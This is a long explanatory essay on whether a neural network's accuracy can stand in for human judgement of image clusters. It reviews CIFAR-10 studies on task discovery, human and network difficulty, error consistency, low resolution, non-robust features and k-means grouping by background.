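In an extreme case from *Task Discovery*, Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022) divided the CIFAR-10 photographs into two equal groups by how green the same pixel was in each. A network trained on these groups sorted 96% of new photographs correctly. Its accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced all the other pixels with noise, but fell to 50% when they randomised only the chosen pixel, so the network had learned the rule. The researchers didn't test people, but a person would be very unlikely to find the rule by looking at the two groups.

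K-means would not produce such groups, because one pixel has almost no effect on the distance between two photographs. However, Atanov and colleagues also searched for other ways to divide CIFAR-10 in two that networks can learn. They trained two networks on the same labels, starting from different random weights, and measured how often the two agreed on new photographs. The agreement was close to 50% with random labels and much higher with labels that put five of the human classes in each group.

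The search found 32 groupings with high agreement that were almost unrelated to one another. Some split images by colour, with blue sky or water in one group and orange in the other. Even labels from an untrained network with random weights led to about 85% agreement, as high as for the human classes. Atanov and colleagues conclude that networks agree on the groupings people understand, but may also agree on some that people don't.

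The groupings matched the human classes more closely when the search used embeddings from SimCLR, a self-supervised method that learns to ignore changes in colour. One grouping then put vehicles together regardless of background. The measure of agreement had not changed, so the improvement came from the embedding. For TopoMap, this suggests that whether people will understand the clusters depends more on the choice of embedding than on the assessor.

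The choice of network matters too. The agreement scores of a convolutional network and a simpler, non-convolutional one correlated at 0.8 on groupings based on the human classes, but at 0.17 once Atanov and colleagues added the groupings they had found with the convolutional network. De Vita and colleagues used one established type of network for each kind of data, so using a different network might have favoured a different map.

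Networks may also rely on a feature that people would ignore. Atanov and colleagues chose training photographs in which the human classes largely coincided with one of the discovered groupings, and test photographs in which the relation was reversed. Accuracy on the ten CIFAR-10 classes was 41%, compared with 78% under a random split. The network had largely sorted images by the discovered grouping, although it was trained on the human labels.

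### Stricter automatic checks

TopoMap's test images get their pseudo-labels from the same clustering as the training images, so the assessor only has to learn existing cluster borders. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2025) recommends a harder test, in which researchers cluster the training and test sets separately and train a classifier on the training clusters. They then compare its predictions for the test set with the test clusters, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings.

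A network can accurately learn clusters that might change with a new sample of data. If k-means has to form two clusters from points scattered evenly over a round disc, it cuts the disc in half, and any angle is as good as any other. A network can learn the cut almost perfectly, so the disc would do very well in TopoMap. But a second sample of points might produce a cut at right angles to the first, and the two groupings would then agree no more than by chance. Real images are less uniform than a disc, so their clusters may well be stable across samples, though people might still not understand them.

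*Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (2022) compares clusters directly with human concepts. The method clusters a network's embeddings and measures how well human labels for the images, such as objects and attributes, predict which cluster an image is in. A cluster of photographs with one particular green pixel would score badly because no human label predicts it. The score is limited by which labels exist. CIFAR-10 comes only with its ten classes, so horses on dark grass and horses on white would have the same label, and the score would not reflect the obvious difference between them.

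### The case for the network, and what changed in the revision

The main argument for the assessor is that it needs neither human judges nor features defined by experts, and the same procedure works for images, speech and text with a suitable network for each. De Vita and colleagues also tried choosing the number of clusters with the silhouette score and similar indices, but none was reliable on all the data sets. They suspect that the data violate the indices' assumptions, such as those about cluster shape. Their own procedure gave a sensible number of clusters for every data set, but they judged this by looking through representative clusters themselves, which is weaker evidence than a blind comparison.

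Using a network's accuracy in place of a human judge assumes that a network, like a person, will separate coherent clusters easily and struggle with incoherent ones. It is plausible that a network will separate coherent clusters easily, but it doesn't follow that it will struggle with incoherent ones. The green pixel is a counterexample, since a network can use it to separate incoherent clusters.

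The first version of the paper, from September 2025, called TopoMap a "semantic discriminator" in its title. A later revision drops "semantic" and states that high accuracy does not guarantee semantically good clusters. It describes the clusters as "mainly driven by image appearance and pixel-level characteristics", as expected from PCA and SVD, and suggests that embeddings designed for a particular kind of data would separate the clusters better and might add semantic meaning.

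In the revision, De Vita and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite problem, that some groupings may be meaningful to people but hard for a network to learn. TopoMap would score these low and might discard them, but they still describe the clusters in the conclusion as "both meaningful and easily distinguishable". They now defend the assessor as a practical tool, citing tests of the finished maps, including whether people could tell the same clusters apart.

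## Do people and networks find the same images difficult?

If the same images are hard for people and for networks, the same pairs of clusters should be hard for both. Most research on whether people and networks find the same images hard uses ordinary recognition, where every image has a correct label such as "horse". The results depend heavily on how researchers measure difficulty.

### Ways to measure difficulty

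A network gives each possible label a probability and outputs the most probable one. That label's probability is the network's confidence, and low confidence suggests a hard image. Researchers can also run many networks on the same image and count how many label it correctly, a measure called agreement.

For people, one option is to record how long they take. *How hard can it be?* (2017) defines the difficulty of a photograph as the time people need to decide whether it contains a given kind of object, and collects such times for 11,540 photographs. Another is to ask many people for a label and see how much they disagree. The usual measure is entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, which Laina and colleagues applied to the labels within a cluster. Here *p* is the share of people who chose a label. Suppose ten people label two photographs:

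- All ten answer "cat": *H* = −1 · log 1 = 0.
- Five answer "cat" and five "dog": *H* = −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5) = 0.69.

People can also rate the difficulty themselves, as they did for pairs of clusters in the study by De Vita and colleagues.

These measures can rank the same images differently. If everyone mistakes a certain deer for a horse, they may all be wrong even though they answer quickly, agree completely and find the photograph easy. People may take several seconds to recognise a half-hidden ship, but all get it right. A network's confidence depends on its training, so a chair photographed from an unusual angle may be hard for the network and easy for a person.

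### Thirteen networks and three sets of human labels

*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) compared people and networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The human answers came from CIFAR-N, which has three separate labels for each photograph. The three sets of labels matched the official CIFAR-10 labels for 82.8%, 81.9% and 82.4% of the photographs.

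The researchers trained thirteen networks on another 40,000 photographs with the uncorrected human labels. The training methods differed mainly in how they limit the effect of wrong labels. The networks' accuracy ranged from 84.5% to 90.0%, and every network was more accurate than any single set of human labels. A majority vote among the three human labels was more accurate than all thirteen networks, at 90.97%.

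Liu and colleagues then ranked the photographs by difficulty and fitted straight lines to the accuracy at each level. When they ranked by network confidence, the line for people had a slope of 0.11, meaning that human accuracy rose by only 11 percentage points as confidence went from 0 to 1. When they ranked by agreement among networks, the slope for people was 0.08. The slope for networks was 1.00 in both cases.

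The result was different when the researchers ranked photographs by how hard people found them. They measured this by response times and entropy in CIFAR-H, another set of labels with at least 47 per photograph. Both people and networks did much worse on photographs that people took longer to label or disagreed about more. Networks therefore seem to struggle with the photographs people find hard, and also with many that people handle well.

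### How much of the asymmetry comes from the measures

The networks' slope of 1.00 is not a real finding. In both fits, the slope is 1.0000 and the intercept is zero to fifteen decimal places, which almost never happens with measured data. For agreement, this is probably because the networks' average accuracy on photographs that 9 of 13 networks get right is 9/13 by definition. Liu and colleagues describe a version that avoids this by using twelve networks to set the difficulty and testing the thirteenth, but such an exact fit suggests that the line doesn't come from that version. The perfect line for confidence is even odder, because nothing in the definitions makes confidence equal to accuracy.

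The lines for people are also misleading. They reach at most 81% for confidence and 76% for agreement, but people were right on about 82% of all photographs, so the lines must be too low for the easy photographs, which make up most of the set. Presumably the fit gave each difficulty level equal weight, regardless of how many photographs it contained.

Careless answers flatten the lines further. A majority vote across the three sets of labels would be right on about 92% of photographs if their mistakes were unrelated, and on about 82%, the same as a single label, if the same photographs misled everyone in the same way. The actual figure is 91%, so many of the wrong labels were probably individual slips. Because a slip can happen on any photograph, no ranking of photographs can predict it. With 47 or more labels per photograph, slips largely average out, which makes the human difficulty measures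 more reliable.

Even with perfect measures, networks could still do worse on the images that are hard for people than people do on the images that are hard for networks. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 photographs are ambiguous, and people and networks each get half of them right. People get all of another 100 right, but networks get only half of those. Both get the remaining 850 right. Networks then score 50% on the photographs that are hard for people and 95% on the rest. People score 83% on the 150 photographs that are hard for networks and 100% on the rest. Their score on those 150 is high because 100 of them are hard only for networks.

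### Seven levels of difficulty

An older experiment suggests that real photographs follow roughly this pattern. Ho-Phuoc (2018), in *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, had 60 students label the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs, six students per photograph. The students could study as many training photographs as they liked and had no time limit. They were right 93.91% of the time, far more often than the labels in CIFAR-N. Human accuracy on CIFAR-10 thus depends a good deal on who labels the photographs and how carefully.

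Ho-Phuoc sorted the photographs into seven levels by how many of the six students got them wrong.

| Level | Students who were wrong | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7,929 |
| 2 | 1 | 1,247 |
| 3 | 2 | 398 |
| 4 | 3 | 212 |
| 5 | 4 | 121 |
| 6 | 5 | 64 |
| 7 | 6 | 29 |

The best of five networks was right on 96.96% of all photographs. Its error rate was 1.36% in level 1, the photographs that all six students got right, and 9.5% in the other levels combined, so human difficulty predicts the network's mistakes quite well. However, about 108 of its roughly 304 mistakes, or about a third, were on level 1 photographs.

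Ho-Phuoc also found that networks did better than people on hard photographs and worse on easy ones. Even LeNet, a simple early network that scored 80.86% overall, did better than people from level 4 upwards. But this comparison is unfair, because the same students' answers define the levels. People score 100% in level 1 and 0% in level 7 by definition, so no network could do better than them in level 1 or worse in level 7. Six new students would probably get a few photographs wrong in level 1 and some right in level 7.

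People and networks agreed more about which classes were hard than about which single photographs were hard. Cats were the hardest class for the students and for all five networks. Most of the photographs that every student got wrong were easy to mistake for another class, such as deer for horses, rather than blurred or noisy.

### Difficulty as viewing time

People with enough time recognise almost everything, so accuracy alone reveals little about which images take more effort. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, therefore limited viewing time, showing people photographs of household objects for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A pattern then interrupted further visual processing, and people chose one of 50 object names. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest time at which more than half of people recognised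 the object.

The researchers collected 200,382 answers on 4,771 photographs, with seven people answering for each photograph at each viewing time. Half of the photographs came from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet, a collection designed to avoid the typical backgrounds and angles of web photographs. Most networks were much less accurate on photographs that people needed longer to recognise. In a smaller laboratory test, people who had 10 seconds were nearly always right, even on the hardest photographs.

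Such photographs were harder for a network in three other ways. The network learned to classify them later in training, reached its final answer in later layers, and failed after smaller changes to the pixels. But together these three measures could sort photographs into short, medium and long viewing times with only 47.7% accuracy, while guessing among three equal groups would give 33%.

ImageNet and ObjectNet are about equally hard for people when difficulty is measured by viewing time, but networks do considerably worse on ObjectNet. Something about ObjectNet's photographs, perhaps their unusual angles, makes them harder for networks but not for people. Ho-Phuoc's results show the same pattern, in which networks do poorly on the images that people find hard and on some others as well.

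### Who makes the same mistakes

Liu and colleagues also compared the wrong labels that people and networks chose. Two networks often chose the same wrong label, while two people, or a person and a network, did so less often. The researchers conclude that people and networks make different mistakes. But their own test found no significant difference between how often a person shared a wrong label with a network and how often with another person (*p* = 0.97). The clearest result is therefore that networks make similar mistakes to each other.

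The paper also gives enough figures to calculate error consistency, κ, which is 0 when errors are unrelated. A network trained in the ordinary way was right on 84.96% of the photographs, and one set of human labels was right on 81.88%. At least one of the two was right on 95.82%, so κ is about 0.11. For the same network and the most accurate of the other twelve networks, at least one was right on 92.34%, so κ is about 0.56. Because the human and network mistakes overlap so little, people can correct many of the network's errors. When Liu and colleagues replaced the network's least confident answers with human ones, its accuracy rose by about five percentage points.

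Networks might resemble one another only because they had the same training labels or the same architecture. To test this, the researchers trained each network on one of the three sets of human labels. In a second experiment, they randomly assigned each network one of three architectures. They compared the sorters, both people and networks, on a subset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, where unrelated sorters would match about 50% of the time. People matched networks in 46% to 50% of cases, and networks matched each other in 57% to 100%.

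Most pairs of networks were near 60%, but a minority were above 80%. The pairs above 80% may well have had the same labels or architecture, though Liu and colleagues don't say. If so, a shared training set or design accounts for much of the resemblance, but not all. They don't report this figure for two sets of human labels, so it's unclear whether people would match each other better than they match networks.

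### How far to trust error consistency

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) offer a simple way to interpret κ in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. If two sorters are equally accurate, κ is the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other while answering the rest independently. The person and the network above are almost equally accurate, so their κ of 0.11 corresponds to copying roughly one answer in nine.

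When the accuracies differ a lot, κ can't be high, because the weaker sorter must make mistakes that the stronger one doesn't. If one sorter is always right, κ is 0 whatever the other does. A network can therefore seem less human-like because it has become more accurate.

The measure is also noisy. Even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval spans about 0.2. Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 images and an accuracy near 75%. When they reanalysed an earlier comparison of people with 52 networks on distorted photographs, people were still clearly more consistent with each other than with networks, but many differences between networks were too small to be reliable.

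### Current models

Newer models are more accurate, but their mistakes have not always become more like people's. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) distorted photographs in six artificial ways, such as covering them with geometric shapes or rebuilding them from many tiny pictures. They tested 58 models and 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds and chose one of 16 classes. The best models generally matched or beat the best person. Error consistency between people and models was between 0 and 0.4, about the same range as for older models. The researchers infer that the models use different strategies from people, though differences in accuracy may explain some of the low values.

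A study from August 2026 found a closer match for a few models. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes of objects such as bears and bicycles, using the answers of ten people from an earlier experiment. They also show that κ can be written as

κ = 2 Cov(*m*, *p*) / (1 − *e*).

Here *m* is 1 if the model is right about an image and 0 if it is wrong, *p* is the share of people who are right about that image, and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the model tends to be right about the images that more people get right. κ therefore measures whether a model and people find the same images difficult.

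The average κ between two people was 0.489, but individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the average person. Only four of those 34 matched the human average for κ, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The other 30 typically reached 78% of that average. All four were commercial models, but other commercial models with similar accuracy did not match the human average. The exact order of the models is not very reliable because there were only 80 images, far fewer than Klein and colleagues recommend.

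Even the typical model's κ of about 0.38 is well above the 0.11 from CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that the silhouettes vary more in difficulty. People got 72% of them right, and some shapes are hard for almost everyone. Most CIFAR-10 photographs are easy, so careless slips make up a larger share of people's mistakes on them.

Huang, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They generated 12,000 sets of an easy, a medium and a hard image, such as a dog in full view, partly hidden and almost completely hidden. In about 80% to 90% of the sets, models never got a harder image right after failing an easier one. However, a language model had defined the three levels, and nobody measured how hard the images were for people. The score would also be high if a model's errors on the three images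 were unrelated. For example, a model that got 90% of easy images, 80% of medium ones and 60% of hard ones right would then follow the pattern in 80% of sets.

As with the cats in CIFAR-10, people and current models agree more about which kinds of task are difficult than about which individual items are. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares people with vision-language models, which process both images and text, on six tasks from a set designed for children. People and models largely found the same tasks difficult, but within a task, the correlation between item difficulty for people and for models was mostly small. For example, people found it easier to mentally rotate flat shapes than solid ones, while the models did better with solid ones. In *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (2025), models did better on the aspects of street scenes that people agreed about, but only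 moderately well on economic activity, even though people agreed fairly closely about it.

A pair of clusters is also a group of images, so people and a network could find the same pairs hard but make mistakes on different images, like the two invented sorters, one of whom sorted by subject and the other by background.

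## What does low resolution do to the features people can use?

De Vita and colleagues had people and a network sort images from the same pairs of clusters. Across pairs, the two accuracies correlated at 0.735 for handwritten digits but only 0.351 for colour photographs. The researchers attribute part of this difference to the small size of the photographs, which people in a pilot had found hard to make out. Shrinking a photograph may remove features that people need, while the network can still use the exact pixel values. If so, people and the network could well find different pairs hard.

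### What shrinking removes

To shrink a photograph from 256×256 to 32×32 pixels, a program replaces each block of 8×8 pixels with a single pixel of roughly the block's average colour, so any variation within the block is lost. If an animal's fur alternates between brightness 100 and 140, and a wall has a uniform brightness of 120, both become the same grey. A row of 32 pixels can show at most 16 alternations of light and dark, so finer patterns such as whiskers or wheel spokes are lost.

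Lowering an image's resolution hardly changes averages over large areas. A blue sky stays blue and at the top, and a dark background stays dark. *How low can you go?* reduced hundreds of paintings, birds and faces to eight different resolutions. People could tell categories apart well above chance at 2×2 pixels, and the paper reports that they also recognised images reduced to a single pixel. Since a single pixel holds only an average colour, people can evidently make some use of colour alone.

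People can still recognise scenes in colour photographs at 32×32 pixels. *80 million tiny images*, by Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, tested this for the collection of web images from which CIFAR-10 comes. Six people sorted 585 colour photographs into 15 kinds of scene, such as kitchens, forests and highways, at sizes from 8×8 to 256×256 pixels. Their accuracy was only 7% lower at 32×32 than at the largest size, but it fell quickly at smaller sizes. Another six people saw the photographs in greyscale and needed about 64×64 pixels for similar accuracy, so colour can make up for some of the missing detail.

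People can use the surroundings to identify small objects at low resolution. In *How many pixels make an image?*, Torralba (2009) found that people could name four to five objects in 32×32 scenes with 80% accuracy, although some of those objects were unrecognisable on their own. For example, a pale smudge on a desk is probably a monitor, but the same smudge would be hard to identify if it were cut out of the picture. Context helps less with CIFAR-10, where a single animal or vehicle often fills most of the photograph.

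Parts of a large object can also shrink to almost nothing. If a horse or a deer is 24 pixels long, its ear may be a single pixel. Ho-Phuoc suspects that low resolution made his students more likely to confuse deer with horses, and expects that they would do better with larger photographs. Still, the students named about 94% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, so most of the objects must be recognisable at this size.

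### How enlargement affects the viewer

On a monitor with 96 pixels per inch, a 32×32 photograph is about 8.5 millimetres wide, so researchers normally enlarge it. The simplest way is to repeat each pixel, so that at ten times the width, each one becomes a square of 100 identical pixels. These squares have sharp edges even where the scene has none, which can distract from the blurred outline of an object such as a horse. Squinting or stepping back often helps because it blurs the squares together.

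Another method, bicubic interpolation, calculates each new pixel from the 16 nearest original ones, which gives a smooth but blurry picture. Neither method adds information about the scene. Torralba and colleagues chose bicubic interpolation because visible pixels impair recognition, and they also varied the size of the pictures on screen. A person's score at "32×32 pixels" may therefore depend partly on how the researchers displayed the photographs.

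Judd, Durand and Torralba, in *Fixations on Low-Resolution Images*, found that smoothing a photograph before shrinking it also pulled its colours towards the average. They stretched the colours back out so that people would not lose colour along with detail. None of this affects a network that receives the original 3,072 numbers.

### Patterns too faint to see

A network can add up thousands of tiny differences that no viewer would notice. Suppose that each of a photograph's 3,072 values, on a scale from 0 to 255, tends to be one level higher or lower depending on whether the photograph belongs to cluster A or B. Some values are higher in A and others in B, in a fixed pattern. Apart from this, the values vary independently with a standard deviation of 40 levels.

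A single value is almost useless for telling A from B. But if a network gives each value the right sign and adds them all up, the cluster shifts the total by 3,072 in one direction or the other, while random variation has a standard deviation of 40 × √3072, or about 2,217. The network then sorts about 92% of the photographs correctly. With 784 values, as in MNIST, it would sort about 76% correctly. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are far from independent, so adding them up would still help, but by less.

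Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call such a pattern useful but not robust. They define a feature as a function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The label *y* is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ*

for some positive *ρ*, which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this remains true, for some positive *γ*, after the worst permitted small change *δ* to the image:

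E[min over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ*.

In the invented example, E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] is about 0.81. Shifting every value by two levels in the wrong direction makes it −0.81, so the feature now indicates the wrong cluster, though the photograph looks the same. A dark background is much more robust because only large, obvious alterations would change it.

Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether networks can learn from such features alone. They altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph very slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to another, randomly chosen class, and relabelled it as that class. The labels would look random to a person, since a photograph that still clearly showed a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these photographs nevertheless classified 63.3% of the original, unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training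 and 10% for guessing.

A few visible features might have leaked into the new labels, so in a stricter version the researchers gave every image in a class the same wrong label. All dogs might be labelled as cats, for example. A network that learned the visible features would then call ordinary dogs cats and do worse than chance. The new network still got 43.7% right, so it must have relied mostly on the faint changes.

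These changes may be less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of the features behind them respond to small patterns that seem meaningless alone but occur with meaningful ones, as a trace of fur texture might with a cat's outline. Others respond to accidental regularities in the dataset. In the first case, people and networks may be responding to different signs of the same cat.

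### Fifty pixels out of a thousand

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) removed most of the pixels from each CIFAR-10 photograph and left the rest unaltered. They repeatedly blanked out the pixels that mattered least to a network's confidence in its answer, until only 5% were left, or about 51 of 1,024. For comparison, they also made versions that kept a random 5%. The table shows the accuracy of three convolutional networks.

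| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full photographs | Full photographs | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Full photographs | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Full photographs | Random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

Four people who saw the selected pixels of 100 photographs named the subject correctly only 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Carter and colleagues suggest that the participants beat chance by using colour, since blue pixels make an airplane or a ship more likely.

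The high scores on selected pixels are weaker evidence about the photographs than they seem. The selection kept whichever pixels best preserved a network's own answer, so the same network was likely to give that answer again. The choice of pixels may also have revealed the answer to new networks, because it depended on that answer. When a ResNet18 network trained on full photographs was given the pixels selected for another ResNet18, it got only 25.8% right.

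The random pixels avoid this problem because they were chosen without regard to the answer. Networks trained on them were right about half the time, using only 51 pixels per image. But those networks had seen 50,000 such images with their labels, whereas the four people had seen no training images. Networks without this training scored 10%, no better than guessing. How well people would do after practice is unknown.

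### What networks overlook, and what they lose

A network can also miss differences that are obvious to people. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) changed random noise step by step until a network's internal response to it almost matched its response to a CIFAR-10 photograph. They asked people whether the result looked more like the photograph or the original noise. For three of four ordinary networks, people chose the photograph only 0.17% of the time, and for the fourth, 9.83%. People guessing would have chosen it about half the time, so the results must have looked plainly like noise.

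These images are artificial, and nothing like them occurs in CIFAR-10. The outcome also depends on the method, because the results contained more of the photograph's visible patterns when Nanda and colleagues added a term that favours natural-looking images. The experiment shows that a network can give the same response to images that look completely different to people, but it does not show how often this happens with real photographs.

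Random noise affects networks more than people, as one would expect if networks depend partly on faint patterns. When Ho-Phuoc added moderate noise to the CIFAR-10 test photographs, his best network's accuracy fell from 96.96% to 60.90%. A person classified 1,000 of the noisy photographs with 90.10% accuracy. The comparison includes only one person, and the networks had not trained on noisy photographs, which would probably have helped them.

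These networks are all old now, and the best models in the 2025 tests by Li, Klein and colleagues generally did at least as well as people on distorted photographs. The early comparisons still show that an image can contain predictive patterns that people don't see.

Networks can use faint patterns in larger photographs too. In the random-label experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, networks reached 87.9% accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger than CIFAR-10's. Carter and colleagues trained a network on a selected 10% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, and it got 71.4% right, compared with about 77% for a network using full photographs. Larger photographs would show people more detail, but would not stop a network from using patterns that people can't see.

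### Fewer pixels, better agreement

People and the network agreed far better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, even though MNIST images have fewer pixels and no colour. Pixel count alone therefore can't explain the lower agreement on CIFAR-10.

Low resolution could still be the explanation if it is judged relative to how complex the content is. A digit is a few strokes on an empty background, and its slant and width extend over many pixels. Even a stroke three pixels thick looks clearly bolder than one two pixels thick. A photograph has to show an animal, its parts, its surroundings and the lighting in the same number of pixels.

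In a study by Judd and colleagues, one of the researchers looked at 168 photographs at several resolutions and estimated the lowest at which each made sense. Photographs of one large object or a simple landscape needed a height of 16 to 32 pixels, those with several objects about 32 to 64, and those with many small details, along with some abstract ones, 64 to 128. By this estimate, 32 pixels are enough for a simple photograph but too few for a complicated one. These figures are rough, because they rest on one person's informal judgement and that person could look at the same photograph at different resolutions.

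In *Motion Parallax Improves Object Recognition in the Presence of Clutter*, 70 people tried to recognise objects at different resolutions in a simulation of vision through a retinal implant. On a plain background, the median recognition rate was 100% at 480×480 pixels and 50% at 20×20. With the resolution kept at 20×20, a little background clutter lowered the rate to 30%, and more clutter lowered it to 10%.

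Recognition can also fail suddenly. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) cropped photographs or lowered their resolution in small steps until most people could no longer identify the object. They enlisted thousands of people, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Less than Meets the Eye*, and compared the smallest version that people still recognised with the slightly smaller version that they didn't. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* reports that the share of correct answers fell between the two versions by an average of 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the computer programs of the time.

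The comparison is biased towards showing a large drop for people, because Ullman and colleagues chose the images at exactly the point where people began to fail. Programs may have had equally sudden drops on other images. The result for people still matters here, because a small difference in pose or cropping could make one 32×32-pixel photograph of a horse easy to recognise and leave another a brown blur.

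### Could low resolution hide the clusters themselves?

These experiments mostly measure whether people can recognise a subject, whereas people in the cluster study had to work out what k-means had grouped together. K-means used numbers from PCA, and the patterns PCA finds in natural photographs are mostly broad areas of light, dark and colour. Torralba and colleagues found that a few of these patterns were enough to approximate the distances between tiny photographs, and they used 19 to search a collection of 79 million.

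Shrinking an image best preserves its broad areas of light and colour, which largely define these clusters. Low resolution should therefore leave most of the defining features visible, even though it hides ears, wheels and faces. This seriously weakens the idea that agreement was poor because people couldn't see the relevant features. It also means the network could sort these clusters without faint patterns, though it may have used some for photographs near a border.

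Low resolution could still have misled people indirectly. Someone who expects the clusters to differ in subject may concentrate on whether a blur is a deer or a dog and overlook that one cluster is darker than the other, much as people overlooked the poor picture quality in the study by Laina and colleagues. Sharper photographs might free people to notice the background, or they might draw even more attention to the subject and make people worse at recovering the clusters.

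### The same clusters at several resolutions

To find out, researchers would have to change the resolution of the images people see while keeping the clusters the same. CIFAR-10 contains only the shrunken photographs, so they would need larger ones, for example from ImageNet. They would shrink these to 32×32 pixels, form clusters with PCA and k-means as De Vita and colleagues did, and train the assessor on the small versions. The clusters and the assessor's accuracy on each pair would then stay fixed, so only the people's results could change.

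People would sort the same photographs at 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 pixels, all enlarged smoothly to the same size on screen. No one should see a photograph at more than one resolution, because a person who has seen the sharp version will recognise the blurred one. Judd and colleagues used this rule with 64 people, eight for each version of an image. A separate group could name what each photograph shows, which would show how much recognition improves with each increase in resolution.

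If low resolution caused the weak agreement, people's accuracy should rise with the number of pixels, and its correlation with the assessor's accuracy should move towards the value for digits. If it becomes easier to name what the photographs show but neither accuracy nor correlation changes, something else must be the cause, perhaps the clusters. If people become less accurate as the photographs become sharper, they are probably sorting by subject, whereas k-means sorted by light and colour.

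Researchers could run the opposite test on the digits by shrinking them to 14×14 or 7×7 pixels, or by keeping them at 28×28 and placing them on photographic backgrounds. If people's performance depends on image complexity relative to resolution, both changes should make them worse at sorting by slant or thickness. Researchers who add backgrounds would have to keep the original clusters, because k-means would otherwise group the digits by background.

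The study would need many more pairs than the 30 that De Vita and colleagues used for each image set, because with two separate samples of 30 pairs, even a rise in the correlation from 0.35 to 0.6 could easily be due to chance. Forty clusters would provide 780 pairs. Comparing people's accuracy on the same pair at different resolutions would also reveal smaller effects than comparing two correlations.

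A simpler test could use CIFAR-10 as it is. Researchers would show half of the participants the class name under each photograph, so they wouldn't have to guess whether it showed a deer or a horse. If trouble recognising the subjects of the photographs lowered people's accuracy, the names should raise it. If the names make people sort by subject even when the clusters differ in background, accuracy should fall.

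## Why do people and networks part over clusters of mixed content?

De Vita and colleagues show horses from three CIFAR-10 clusters. The horses have dark backgrounds in one cluster, white backgrounds in another and light outdoor scenes in the third. But the clusters generally mix several classes, so the one with dark backgrounds probably also contains deer, dogs and trucks. The images in such a cluster share only a certain look, so a person who sorts them by subject will get many wrong. Nothing in a network's training on the cluster numbers favours sorting by subject.

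### How a horse ends up next to a truck

K-means compares images by squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values, so two images with the same background can be closer than two images of the same animal. In an invented example, three greyscale photographs of 32×32 pixels each show an animal of brightness 100 that covers 300 of the 1,024 pixels. The first shows a horse on a dark background of brightness 40, the second shows the same horse on a white background of brightness 220, and the third shows a deer on the dark background. The two horse photographs differ by 180 levels in 724 background pixels, so their squared distance is 724 × 180², or about 23.5 million. If the deer's outline differs from the horse's in 100 pixels, by 60 levels each, the squared distance between the two photographs with dark backgrounds is only 360,000. Even if the deer and the horse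 were in parts of the picture that didn't overlap, only 600 pixels would differ, for a squared distance of about 2.2 million. A truck on a dark background would also be close to the horse on the dark background.

PCA compression changes little about this. The average squared distance between two images is twice the total variance, so if the 98 numbers per photograph account for the usual 90% of the variance, they also preserve 90% of the average squared distance.

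Each k-means centre is the average of about 1,500 photographs. The average of many dark photographs with different subjects is a dark picture with a vague lighter patch, and k-means assigns a new photograph that resembles this picture to the cluster, whatever the photograph shows.

### Looking for the animal

In the study by De Vita and colleagues, participants saw 15 examples from each of two clusters and then sorted new images from both. Of those who sorted photographs, 83% said they had considered the subject and 60% the colour.

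Suppose animals make up 70% of a dark cluster and 40% of a white one, and the rest are vehicles. Someone who puts every animal in the dark cluster and every vehicle in the white one sorts 70% of the dark images and 60% of the white ones correctly, or 65% on average. This method scores 50% if both clusters have the same mix of subjects, while sorting by background might score 95% on either pair. This person's accuracy depends on how much the clusters differ in subject, and the network's depends on how different they look, so the two accuracies need not rise and fall together. That could produce a correlation as weak as the 0.351 for photographs even if people saw every image clearly.

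Fifteen examples can also suggest a difference in subject that doesn't exist. If each of the ten classes makes up a tenth of both clusters, the number of horses among the examples will differ by three or more about 12% of the time. In well over half of all pairs, at least one class will show a gap that large. A viewer who sees four frogs from one cluster and one from the other may reasonably conclude that frogs belong with the first.

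### Why digits cause less trouble

With handwritten digits, people and k-means can use much the same features. The images differ mainly in which digit they show and how somebody wrote it. Thickening a 40-pixel-long stroke from two pixels to three changes about 40 pixels from blank to ink. Slanting the stroke moves its ends sideways and changes dozens more. These changes affect many pixels and are easy to see. Participants reported considering the digit itself (73%), its boldness (65%) and its orientation (58%), and k-means probably responded to all three.

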